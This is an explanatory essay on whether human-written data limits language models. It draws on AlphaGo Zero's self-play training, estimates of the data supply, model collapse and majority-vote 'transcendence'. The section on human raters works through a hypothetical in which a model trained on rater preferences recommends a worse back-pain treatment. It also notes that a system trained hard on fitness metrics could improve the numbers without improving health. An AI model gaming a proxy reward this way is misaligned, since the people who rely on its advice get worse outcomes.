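# Is human data a limit for language models? The AlphaGo Zero precedent and what carries over

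## How AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's artificial-intelligence lab in London, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier AlphaGo programs first studied human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random moves, learned by playing against itself, and went on to beat them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text that people wrote and answers that people rated. Does that human material limit what they can do, and could they get past that limit by generating and grading their own?

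Many people have taken AlphaGo Zero's success as a reason to think that human data limits language models. DeepMind encouraged this view in its announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), which attributed the program's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The experiments support some parts of that explanation much better than others, and seeing which parts requires some background on both Go programs and language models.

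### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of what came next in the text. The resulting base model can plausibly continue a recipe or a contract, but it often won't answer a question, because in ordinary text a question may well be followed by another question.

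Next, developers train the base model on demonstrations, such as questions with good answers that people wrote. The model is still trained to predict the next piece of text, but on more selective data. People then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each pair. Developers train a second network to predict those choices and use its predictions to score new answers. Human data means the text, demonstrations, answers and ratings that people produce and developers train on.

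Developers use the scores in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model produces an answer and receives a score called the reward, and the training procedure makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. A program can provide the reward instead of a person when it can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, and developers now use such rewards heavily.

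In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible move or output. A language model is a policy whose moves are pieces of text. A value estimate is a forecast, made partway through a game or a text, of the reward at the end. In Go, it is a judgement of who is winning.

### The training loop

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player has up to 362 options each turn, 361 points and a pass, and no computer can follow all the possible sequences of moves to the end.

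*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) describes one network with two outputs. Given a position, the network returns p, a list of probabilities over the moves, and v, a number between −1 and +1 that predicts whether the player to move will lose (−1) or win (+1). The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are noise at first.

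AlphaGo Zero doesn't play straight from p. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead selectively from the current position. During training each search consisted of 1,600 simulations and took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation walks forward from the current position, one move at a time, until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. At each step it takes the move a with the highest value of

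Q(a) + k · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Here N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions they reached, P(a) is the network's initial probability for the move, and k is a constant. The second term is large for moves that have a high initial probability and few visits. It shrinks as visits accumulate, so the choice depends increasingly on Q(a). When the search reaches a new position, the network computes p and v for it, and the search includes v in the running average of every move on the path.

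After the simulations, the visit counts become a new set of move probabilities, π. Each move's probability is proportional to its visit count N(a) raised to the power 1/τ, where the temperature τ controls how much of the probability goes to the most-visited move. Silver and colleagues report that moves chosen using π are usually much stronger than those chosen using p. A policy improvement step is a procedure like this one, which turns a policy into a stronger but slower one for the original policy to copy.

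The program plays both sides of a game in this way. At the end the rules determine the winner, recorded as z: +1 for a position if the player to move there went on to win, −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The second is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to produce, without searching, the move probabilities that the search took 1,600 simulations to find. The last term discourages large parameters, which guards against memorising particular games. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which start from better initial move probabilities and evaluations.

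DeepMind ran self-play, training and evaluation continuously. The strongest network so far played 25,000 games against itself per round, while training drew positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. Each candidate network played 400 games against the current best and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. To keep the games varied, the program chose its first 30 moves in each game at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited each move, and it mixed noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search.

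One training target, the winner z, comes from the rules of Go, whatever the network predicts. The other, the search probabilities π, rests largely on the network's own value estimates, so it could in principle be wrong in the same ways as the network. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), a study of AlphaGo Zero's successor, states that search improves the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. Training on real game results keeps correcting those estimates, and I think the rest of the loop depends on this correction.

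Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, gave a more exact account of what the search does. They showed that its visit proportions approximate the probabilities y that maximise

q·y − λ·KL(p, y)

where q lists the search's evaluations of the moves and KL measures how far y has moved from the network's original p. So the search looks for high-value moves while paying a price for leaving the network's first opinion. The price, λ, falls roughly with the square root of the number of simulations, and a long search therefore relies more on what it found and less on p. The same analysis explains a weakness. Programs of this family do well when simulations are plentiful relative to the number of possible moves, and much worse when they are scarce. AlphaGo Zero had more than four simulations for each of the 362 moves.

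### One position, with numbers

Suppose a position offers three sensible moves, A, B and C. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The network's probabilities are p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so it prefers A. After 1,600 simulations the visit counts are 400, 1,000 and 200. At temperature 1 the search probabilities are simply the shares of visits:

π = (400/1,600, 1,000/1,600, 200/1,600) = (0.25, 0.625, 0.125)

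The search now favours B over the network's first choice, and a small difference in average evaluation is enough to produce this result. With the constant k set to 1, the three moves would be equally attractive for the next simulation at these visit counts if their average evaluations were about 0.100 for A, 0.138 for B and 0.110 for C. C gets half as many visits as A despite its slightly better evaluation, because the network initially gave it a lower probability.

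Now suppose the network had predicted v = 0.1, a nearly even game, and the player to move went on to win, so z = 1. The value term of the loss is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy term is 1.127 (with natural logarithms), and it would fall to 0.900 if p matched π exactly. Training therefore raises v, raises the probability of B, and lowers the probabilities of A and C. One game is weak evidence, since the player may have won despite choosing B, but such chance results mostly cancel out over millions of games.

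### Why the loop did not collapse

Learning purely from self-play, in which a system generates its own experience by playing against copies of itself, had a poor reputation before 2017. A program can learn to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones, and so keep changing without getting stronger overall. David Silver, the project's lead researcher, took questions on Reddit when the paper came out and acknowledged that DeepMind's first attempts had been quite unstable. He credited the search with making training more stable. The search improves the policy by a large step, which the network then copies, whereas more common methods change the policy a little at a time and can undo earlier gains.

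Thomas Anthony, who had been working on a very similar algorithm, gave a fuller explanation in the same discussion. A network without lookahead can learn to steer towards positions it plays badly, because its opponent is a copy that plays them badly too. The opponent's errors then make the network's play look stronger than it is. Search tends to find the better reply before the network learns this habit. Anthony had also tried his algorithm without the slowly changing pool of games, the added noise or the board reflections, and training stayed stable each time, which rules out some rival explanations. Neither he nor Silver described a matching run without search, though, so the case for search is well argued but not directly tested.

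AlphaGo Zero learned without examples of human play, but it did have some knowledge of Go, which "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" lists in its Methods section. The program was given the exact rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. Its network took in the board as a grid, and its training used the fact that the rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected. DeepMind's engineers also brought experience from the earlier AlphaGo programs.

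### What the two training runs produced

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch. The shorter run lasted about three days, used a network of 20 blocks (groups of layers) and generated 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, this version overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the same time limits as the Lee Sedol match.

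The longer run lasted about 40 days and used a 40-block network and 29 million games. DeepMind then held a tournament at five seconds a move and rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

| Program | Human games in training | Hardware for play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | None | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
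| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | None | Not stated | 3,055 |

(TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. GPUs are graphics processors that do similar work. AlphaGo Fan is the 2015 version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui.)

The bottom row shows the fully trained network playing without search, choosing whichever move it rated most probable. It was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, and search added 2,130 Elo points. So after 29 million games, the policy improvement step (search) still produced much stronger play than the network it was training.

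During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what human players know, including standard corner sequences, and later preferred variations that were new to professionals. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

AlphaGo Zero used computation in place of human games. *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (Quanta Magazine, 2017) reports that earlier versions drew on 100,000 amateur games, so the three-day run generated about 49 times as many games and the 40-day run about 290 times as many. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) estimates that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master each took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, over ten times as many as any earlier model. No language model in its data reached that amount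 until 2020.

### Two comparisons with human data

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is a poor measure of how much human data held AlphaGo Lee back, because the two systems differed in much more than their training games. AlphaGo Lee used an older type of network, with separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of those design choices by training four networks on the same self-play games. The newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. The gap between AlphaGo Lee and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero is 1,446 points. Elo gains from different tests can't simply be added together, but better engineering could plausibly account for most of the difference.

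Two other results bear more directly on human data, and accounts of AlphaGo Zero often run them together.

In one test of imitation, DeepMind trained the 20-block network on human games from KGS, an online Go server, mainly to predict the players' moves and, with much less weight, the winners. A player built on this network was better at first than the self-taught one, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves even after its player fell behind. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted the move correctly 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training and 51.3% after 40 days.

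This comparison is much cleaner than the match with AlphaGo Lee because the architecture was the same, but it is still limited as evidence about imitation in general. The KGS games were by amateurs, so the network was copying players well below the best. It may also have been handicapped by its judgement of positions. To stop it from memorising results, DeepMind gave the prediction of winners only a hundredth of the normal weight in training. The paper is inconsistent about the effect. According to the main text, the human-trained network was better at predicting the results of professional games, but the error figures at the back are lower for AlphaGo Zero (0.177 against 0.207). If those figures are right, some of the human-trained player's weakness came from poor value estimates, and a larger or stronger collection of games might have narrowed the gap.

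Satinder Singh, a University of Michigan computer scientist who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that a learner that copies people can at best become good at copying them, and will miss new insights in many complex situations. Silver made a narrower claim on Reddit, saying that supervised learning alone, meaning training on human examples, reached a surprisingly high level, but that reinforcement learning took the program far beyond human level.

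The other result compares AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master, which did far more than imitate human play. Master used the same type of network, reinforcement learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games. It also kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-designed input features and its rollouts, which are fast simulated games that help to judge a position. Master beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Months later, the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days beat Master 89–11.

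The *Nature* paper states that Master's training started with supervised learning on human data. Andy Okun's *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (2017), a report from a Go summit in China that May, instead describes a talk by Silver in which Master's networks were said to have learned entirely from games that earlier AlphaGo versions had played against themselves. I would go with the paper, but the difference matters little here because those earlier versions had themselves learned from human games. On either account, Master depended on human play, and most of the later learning came from self-play.

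The Methods section doesn't give enough detail to tell how much of Master's 89–11 defeat was due to that human start. AlphaGo Zero played the match with its 40-block network after 40 days of training, but Silver and colleagues don't give the depth of Master's network or how long it trained. The two programs also differed in their features and use of rollouts, so the effect of the human games can't be isolated. DeepMind had also retuned the search settings for the 40-day run, using the network from the three-day run. The size of the gap looks reliable, because a lead of 327 Elo points implies a win rate of about 87%, close to the 89 games out of 100 that AlphaGo Zero won. But Silver warned in the Reddit discussion that AlphaGo, being trained by self-play, was especially good at beating weaker versions of itself, so the lead may not carry over to other opponents.

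The claim that human games held Master back is a reasonable guess, but the paper reports no direct test of it. A clean test would train two identical networks, one starting from random parameters and one from human games, with the same inputs, search and training time. A Reddit user asked Silver a similar question, whether a program that began with AlphaGo Lee's style of play would end up in the same place as AlphaGo Zero or whether the old patterns would spoil something, but Silver's reply was about ladders.

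Master is nonetheless strong evidence that a program trained first on human games can surpass human level. Reinforcement learning made it superhuman by a wide margin, even if starting from human games left it weaker than it could have been.

A base model resembles the network DeepMind trained on KGS games, because it is trained only to predict what people did next. The language models people use today are closer to AlphaGo Master, because they start with a great deal of human data and then go through reinforcement learning. The resemblance is only partial. Master's reward was the actual result of a game, and a search gave it better moves to copy at every turn, while a language model's reward is often only a prediction of what a human rater would like. Still, anyone who argues from Go that human text must limit language models to a human level has to explain why human games did not limit Master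 in the same way.

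## Three meanings of "limit": supply, imitation and judgement

People who say that human data limits language models may be making any of three claims. The supply claim is that developers will run out of text that people wrote. The imitation claim, or imitation ceiling, is that a system trained to copy people cannot do better than the people it copies. The judgement claim is that if human raters decide the reward, a model won't learn strategies that the raters undervalue, however well those strategies would have worked.

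Removing one of these limits may not affect the others. A second internet of human text would end a shortage of data but would not raise the imitation ceiling. If a model did get past that ceiling, raters could still mark down its best ideas.

AlphaGo Zero has little relevance to supply, because DeepMind hadn't run short of human games when it chose to train the program without them. The program could learn from games against itself instead because the rules of Go determine who won, and no such rules exist for essays. AlphaGo Zero is more relevant to imitation, since it became stronger than a player built on a network that DeepMind had trained to copy human games.

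AlphaGo Zero is only partial evidence that human judgement is a limit. It learned from the results of games alone and came to prefer variations that were new to professionals, so a reward without human raters can lead to strategies that experts have missed. But the earlier AlphaGo programs also learned from game results, and none of the programs took its reward from human raters, so DeepMind never measured how much relying on raters would have weakened play.

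### Silver and Sutton's argument

The best-known case for moving language models beyond human data comes from Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay of 2025. Richard Sutton, Silver's co-author, also co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Their argument draws on all three meanings of "limit". Its premises are roughly these:

1. Copying people is enough for competence at many tasks, but it has not produced superhuman performance across many important ones, and probably cannot.
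2. Developers have used up, or soon will, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong model. Progress that relies only on such data is slowing.
3. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people now understand, so existing human data cannot contain them.
4. Further progress needs data that improves as the model improves. A fixed recipe for generating data won't do, because the model soon outgrows it. Experience, meaning data from a system's own interaction with an environment, will.
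5. When experts judge an action without seeing its consequences, the system cannot discover better strategies that those experts underrate. Rewards should come from the consequences.
6. Human reasoning contains mistakes, and a system trained to reason as people do inherits them unless it can test its ideas against the world.

The second premise is about supply and is the easiest to check against numbers. Silver and Sutton call the slowdown demonstrable but give no figures for it.

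Contrary to the third premise, a result's absence from the data doesn't show that a system trained on the data can't reach it. A new theorem is in no existing book, but the axioms and most of the methods for proving it may be. Silver and Sutton's own main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more while a formal proving system checked its work, and it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGo Master also improved a great deal after starting from human data.

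The fifth premise contains the essay's most quoted idea, that relying on human prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". Silver and Sutton use the term "human prejudgement" for a rating that an expert gives before anyone knows how the action turned out. They object to the timing of the judgement, but accept people as a source of reward. For example, an expert who approves of a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it tasted good is supplying what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, one that measures a consequence.

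Silver and Sutton support the sixth premise with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in objects, one trained on thought from 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved from each explanation to the next by running experiments and revising their principles. An agent that cannot do this would become what they call "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

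Silver had left DeepMind by January 2026 to found a company (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*). In an interview with WIRED that year, he gave a simpler version, describing a language model trained in a world where everyone believes the earth is flat. Every book the model learned from would contain the error, and everyone who rated its answers would share it. More text from the same world would only repeat it. The example is a good test for the arguments below, because some ways of beating human sources work well only when the sources don't all share the same error.

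### How much human text is left

The usual estimates of the supply of text come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch measures text in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads. A token averages about 0.8 English words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) originally projected that developers would have used all the high-quality text by 2024.

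That date has since moved by about four years. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the group's 2024 revision, gives two reasons. The 2022 estimate assumed that good data was about half web pages and half curated sources such as books and papers, which gave a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Later work showed that carefully filtered web text can be better for training than curated sources, and there is far more of it, so the estimate rose fivefold. Other researchers found that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five times.

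The revised estimate is about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, or 240 trillion words, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated with 80% confidence that developers would reach the point of using all of it between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation gives a date within that range. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, and training datasets have been growing 2.7-fold a year. Three years of growth at that rate would bring 15 trillion tokens to about 295 trillion in 2027.

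How long the stock of text lasts depends partly on how developers use their computing power. For a given amount of computing power, there is a best balance between the size of the model and the amount of text. Companies often train a smaller model on more text than this, because smaller models are cheaper to run for customers. Epoch AI calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers used five times the balanced amount of text, and only until 2025 if they used a hundred times that amount. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used about ten times the balanced amount.

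In 2025 Epoch AI published a broader forecast, *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind. It keeps the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and concludes that the largest training runs could use all public human text before 2030, but that data overall probably won't run out by then. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, though this estimate depends on a rough conversion between pixels and words, and nobody knows how much training on more video would improve a model's reasoning. The other substitute for human text is text written by models.

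Running out of text would not stop progress immediately, because developers could still train larger models on the same text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this would bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before they flattened out.

So the supply claim is broadly right about pretraining on public human text, give or take several years, but it is much weaker for training as a whole. Where a program can check the answers, a model can generate a large amount of training text from a small amount of human data. One example is R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that works through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems with checkable answers led to trillions of tokens of model-written attempts, or very roughly 100,000 generated tokens for each human one.

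### Text that models write

Language models can write more than enough text to train on. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or some 36 trillion a year. The worry is that training on such text makes models worse.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues set out the standard version of this worry in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement set of articles, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. Each generation did worse at predicting real text. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

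Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a fact makes up one in every thousand statements in the original text, and the model copies that frequency perfectly. A sample of a thousand statements will miss the fact with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The next model, trained on that sample, then has no examples of the fact to learn from. Rare material therefore disappears first, and common material takes its place. Imperfect training adds further errors.

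In that experiment each generation's output replaced the previous data, but real developers have no reason to delete the human text they already hold. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024. In their tests, which included small language models trained on children's stories, the models got steadily worse when new data replaced the old at each round, but not when it was added to the old. OpenAI's models had written the stories, so the "real" data in that test wasn't human. Shumailov's group had seen a hint of the same effect, with only slight damage when they kept a tenth of the original articles at every round.

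Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved the point for linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Call the error from fitting one round of real data E. If each round's data replaces the last, every round adds a fresh error of the same size, and after n rounds the expected error is

n · E

If the data accumulates, the nth round supplies only one nth of the dataset, so its noise shifts the fit by only one nth as much. Squaring that shift gives its contribution to the error, and the total is

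(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. The result is for linear regression rather than language models, but the small-scale experiments were consistent with it.

The reply shows that model-written text need not ruin later models, but it doesn't show that such text makes them better. In the regression case, the error still ends up as much as 64% higher than with the real data alone, and the dataset grows every round. In both studies, the researchers fed the models' output back without selecting the good parts, so it could contain nothing the models had not already learned. Epoch AI makes a similar point in a footnote to its 2025 forecast, and adds that developers can generate data using more than what a model has already learned, for instance by running the code it writes. In 2024, Epoch AI thought model-written data had reliably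 improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, where output is easy to check.

### Predicting people and copying them

Two well-known objections to the imitation ceiling start from what a network is trained to do in pretraining. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their prime factors, and one line reads 8,633, 89, 97. The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a network has to factor 8,633 to predict the rest of the line. Nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers on an ordinary computer.

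Science papers work the same way. The researchers copied their results from an instrument, but a network that predicts the results section from the methods section has to anticipate how the experiment turned out. Yudkowsky therefore argues that the training task keeps rewarding improvement even after a network matches the cleverest person who ever posted anything.

That seems right about the task, but it leaves open how far training gets with it and whether the extra skill would show in the network's output. If someone asks a network that is superb at predicting mediocre chess players to continue a mediocre player's game, it will produce a mediocre move, because that is the correct prediction.

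Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, addressed this second difficulty in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested asking a good enough network what a person of great insight and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, he argued, the network might extrapolate from what it has learned about how people's qualities affect their writing. Sutskever offered this as a possibility, without experimental evidence, and a learned pattern is likely to be least reliable when extrapolated beyond the best examples.

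### Averaging out mistakes

Experiments support a more modest way past the imitation ceiling. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, began with a proof that seems to favour the ceiling. Suppose k experts contribute equally to the training data, and expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A network that copies the data perfectly learns the average:

f(y|x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y|x)

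If each answer earns a fixed score, a network that perfectly copies a group of experts has an expected score equal to the average of theirs. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the network's expected score can't be higher than the best expert's.

But developers can lower the sampling temperature, the same kind of setting that AlphaGo Zero applied to its visit counts, so that the model nearly always gives the answer with the highest learned probability. Zhang and colleagues showed that this amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Lowering the temperature can even improve on a single expert whose mistakes are random, because the right answer is still that expert's most common one.

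The researchers tested the idea on chess by training networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in game records. The records came from Lichess, a free chess site whose database for January to October 2023 held about a billion games. The researchers gave the networks no board or rules, and trained each one only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500 on a scale similar to Elo. They then rated the networks by playing them against the chess program Stockfish.

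At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, though a later passage in the paper puts the weaker of the two nearer 1450. At temperature 1, where the networks make mistakes as often as the players they imitate, this advantage disappeared. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per position, with much larger gains in a few positions. That fits the explanation, since a weak player typically plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different places.

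The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player is not simply a 2000-rated player with errors added. Consistent with this, the stronger players' moves were less varied in common positions, though three networks are a small sample. Zhang and colleagues also caution that averaging out errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of a human expert.

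The arithmetic of voting explains both the gain and its limits. Take five experts who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

The total is 0.683, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such experts, it would be right about 98% of the time. A model that learns from their pooled answers and always gives the most common one gets the same benefit.

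Suppose instead that the five experts all learned from the same textbook, which is wrong on 40% of the questions. Each expert is still right 60% of the time, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is also right only 60% of the time. Adding more experts who learned from that textbook would not improve the majority's accuracy.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If five experts each have a 40% chance of being right on a question, their majority is right only 32% of the time, even if their errors are independent. In Silver's imagined world, where almost everyone believes the earth is flat, the majority is wrong, and lowering the temperature would only remove the occasional correct answer.

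In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked what else a model could gain from its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, so that no model could have already learned the facts, and simulated experts who were each right about some of the facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on paragraphs the experts generated.

With 100 experts who each had a random 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. Each question had many possible wrong answers and the experts' errors were scattered among them, so the right answer could win with a small share of the vote. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among such experts would almost always have been wrong.

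As Abreu and colleagues point out, people often share their misconceptions, and voting then fails. Their next mechanism, skill selection, can survive this as long as people write mostly about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about law, a model that copies the typical sentence about law is mainly copying lawyers. For two experts, a and b, they proved that the model can beat both only if

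E[(r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well each expert does on a question, g is the share of the text on that question that comes from each, and E is the average over questions. In words, whoever knows more about a subject must tend to write more about it. In their simulations a model could reach high accuracy even when each expert had only a small fraction of the facts right, if there were enough experts and they kept to their own subjects.

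The last mechanism, skill generalization, comes closest to discovery. For example, one expert has written which town a person was born in, and another has written which country that town is in. Neither could name the person's country of birth, but a model that has learned both facts in a compatible form might. Much research consists of combining results from people who never met, so a model could discover a lot this way.

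None of these mechanisms corrects an error shared by everyone in the data, but Yudkowsky's argument suggests that learning to predict the data might. People who believed in a flat earth would still write down what they saw. Their sailors would record that a ship's hull disappears over the horizon before its mast, and their travellers that new stars appear in the southern sky. A network would predict those records better if it modelled the earth as round. Human text therefore contains evidence about the world as well as people's opinions about it, and Silver's example somewhat understates what a predictor could extract.

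The network would still write that the earth is flat, because that is what people in its world write next. It would need further training to write what its other calculations imply, and the raters in that world would mark the right answer wrong.

### When the raters are the limit

Kahn illustrates the judgement limit with AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move was so unusual that the expert commentators took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be a key to the win. Kahn suggests that human raters scoring each move as it was played might have given it a thumbs-down.

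The program that played move 37 had first learned from human games. This did not prevent it from finding the move, because its later reward came from winning. A reward based on the commentators' opinion might have prevented it. The example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Kahn attributes to reinforcement learning purists such as Silver, that AI will need to discard human knowledge and start from first principles.

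A small example with invented numbers shows how the damage would arise in a language model. Suppose a model can recommend either of two treatments for back pain. Treatment A helps 50% of patients and treatment B helps 65%, but doctors who read the two recommendations prefer A 70% of the time. In the usual method, the network that predicts the raters' choices assigns each answer a score, r, such that

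probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A 70% preference for A gives it a score ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than B's. Developers then train the model to earn a high score, with a penalty, weighted by β, for moving far from its original probabilities. The optimal model under that rule multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(0.85/β). If the model began with even odds and β is 0.5, the odds become about 5.4 to 1, and the model recommends A, the worse treatment, 84% of the time. Hiring more doctors would only measure the 70% more precisely. If the reward were whether the patient recovered, training would favour B.

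This is another case of shared error, and it can happen even with good doctors if their preference is systematically wrong. Random disagreement among raters mostly cancels out, as it did among the chess players.

Human judgement may limit a model less than the word "impenetrable" suggests, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. A mathematician may follow a proof that she would never have found, so a model that she rewards for convincing proofs can become better at finding them than she is. The limit is what raters can recognise, which in some fields is far beyond what they can produce. The gap is much smaller when a good answer looks wrong at first, as AlphaGo's move 37 did, or when an error takes an expert days to find. Replacing the raters with another model doesn't by itself remove the limit, because that model probably learned its standards from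 human text.

Silver and Sutton's remedy, rewarding a system for the consequences of its actions, still allows a good deal of human involvement. They propose a reward that combines measurements according to what a user wants. For someone who asks to get fitter, it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the user's reports of satisfaction would adjust the mixture over time. The user then judges whether they got what they wanted, which people can usually do better than judging whether advice is good. But someone still has to decide that steps and heart rate are a fair measure of fitness, and a system trained hard on those numbers could improve them without making anyone healthier.

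### Evidence that would settle each claim

For supply, the date when public text runs out matters less than what happens to models trained mainly on generated text in fields where that text is hard to check, such as history or business strategy. Gains in mathematics and coding don't show what would happen in those fields, and neither do experiments that show only that models didn't collapse.

A test of the imitation ceiling must be one in which voting cannot help. Developers could train a base model only on text from before some discovery, give it the observations available at the time, and see whether it reaches the conclusion that every writer of the time had missed. Success would count against the flat-earth argument in a way that a chess network rated 1500 cannot. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might be too small or have too little old text to learn from.

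The obvious way to test whether human judgement limits a model is to train two copies of it on the same questions, rewarding one according to expert ratings and the other according to actual outcomes. The questions would have to include some that experts are known to get wrong in a consistent direction, because the two rewards would mostly agree on the rest. Medicine and economic forecasting would both be suitable, although the results of a treatment can take years to arrive, while a rating takes minutes.

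## What Go provides that language does not

Silver and colleagues say AlphaGo Zero's method applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the whole position. Few of the tasks people give language models fit this description. AlphaGo Zero's training loop relied on five properties of Go. Some language tasks share several of these properties, and others share none.

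### A perfect, cheap simulator

A simulator takes a situation and an action and returns the situation that follows. The rules of Go provide one that is always accurate and takes almost no compute to run, so AlphaGo Zero could simulate thousands of moves without playing them.

When a language model adds a word to a text, the result is just the old text plus that word. But the consequences that matter usually occur outside the text, such as what happens to a patient who follows the model's advice or how a customer reacts to its letter. The model can predict those consequences, but its predictions come from its training data and may repeat the errors in it. In a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he didn't think a perfect simulator of human biology existed. He also noted that it takes a long time to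 find out whether a drug extends human life, however fast a model thinks.

### A verdict on every finished game

The second property is a rule that gives every finished attempt a correct score. Even Go needed an adjustment to have one, because the usual human ways of counting are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero under Tromp-Taylor rules, which can score any final position, and ended any game that reached 722 moves.

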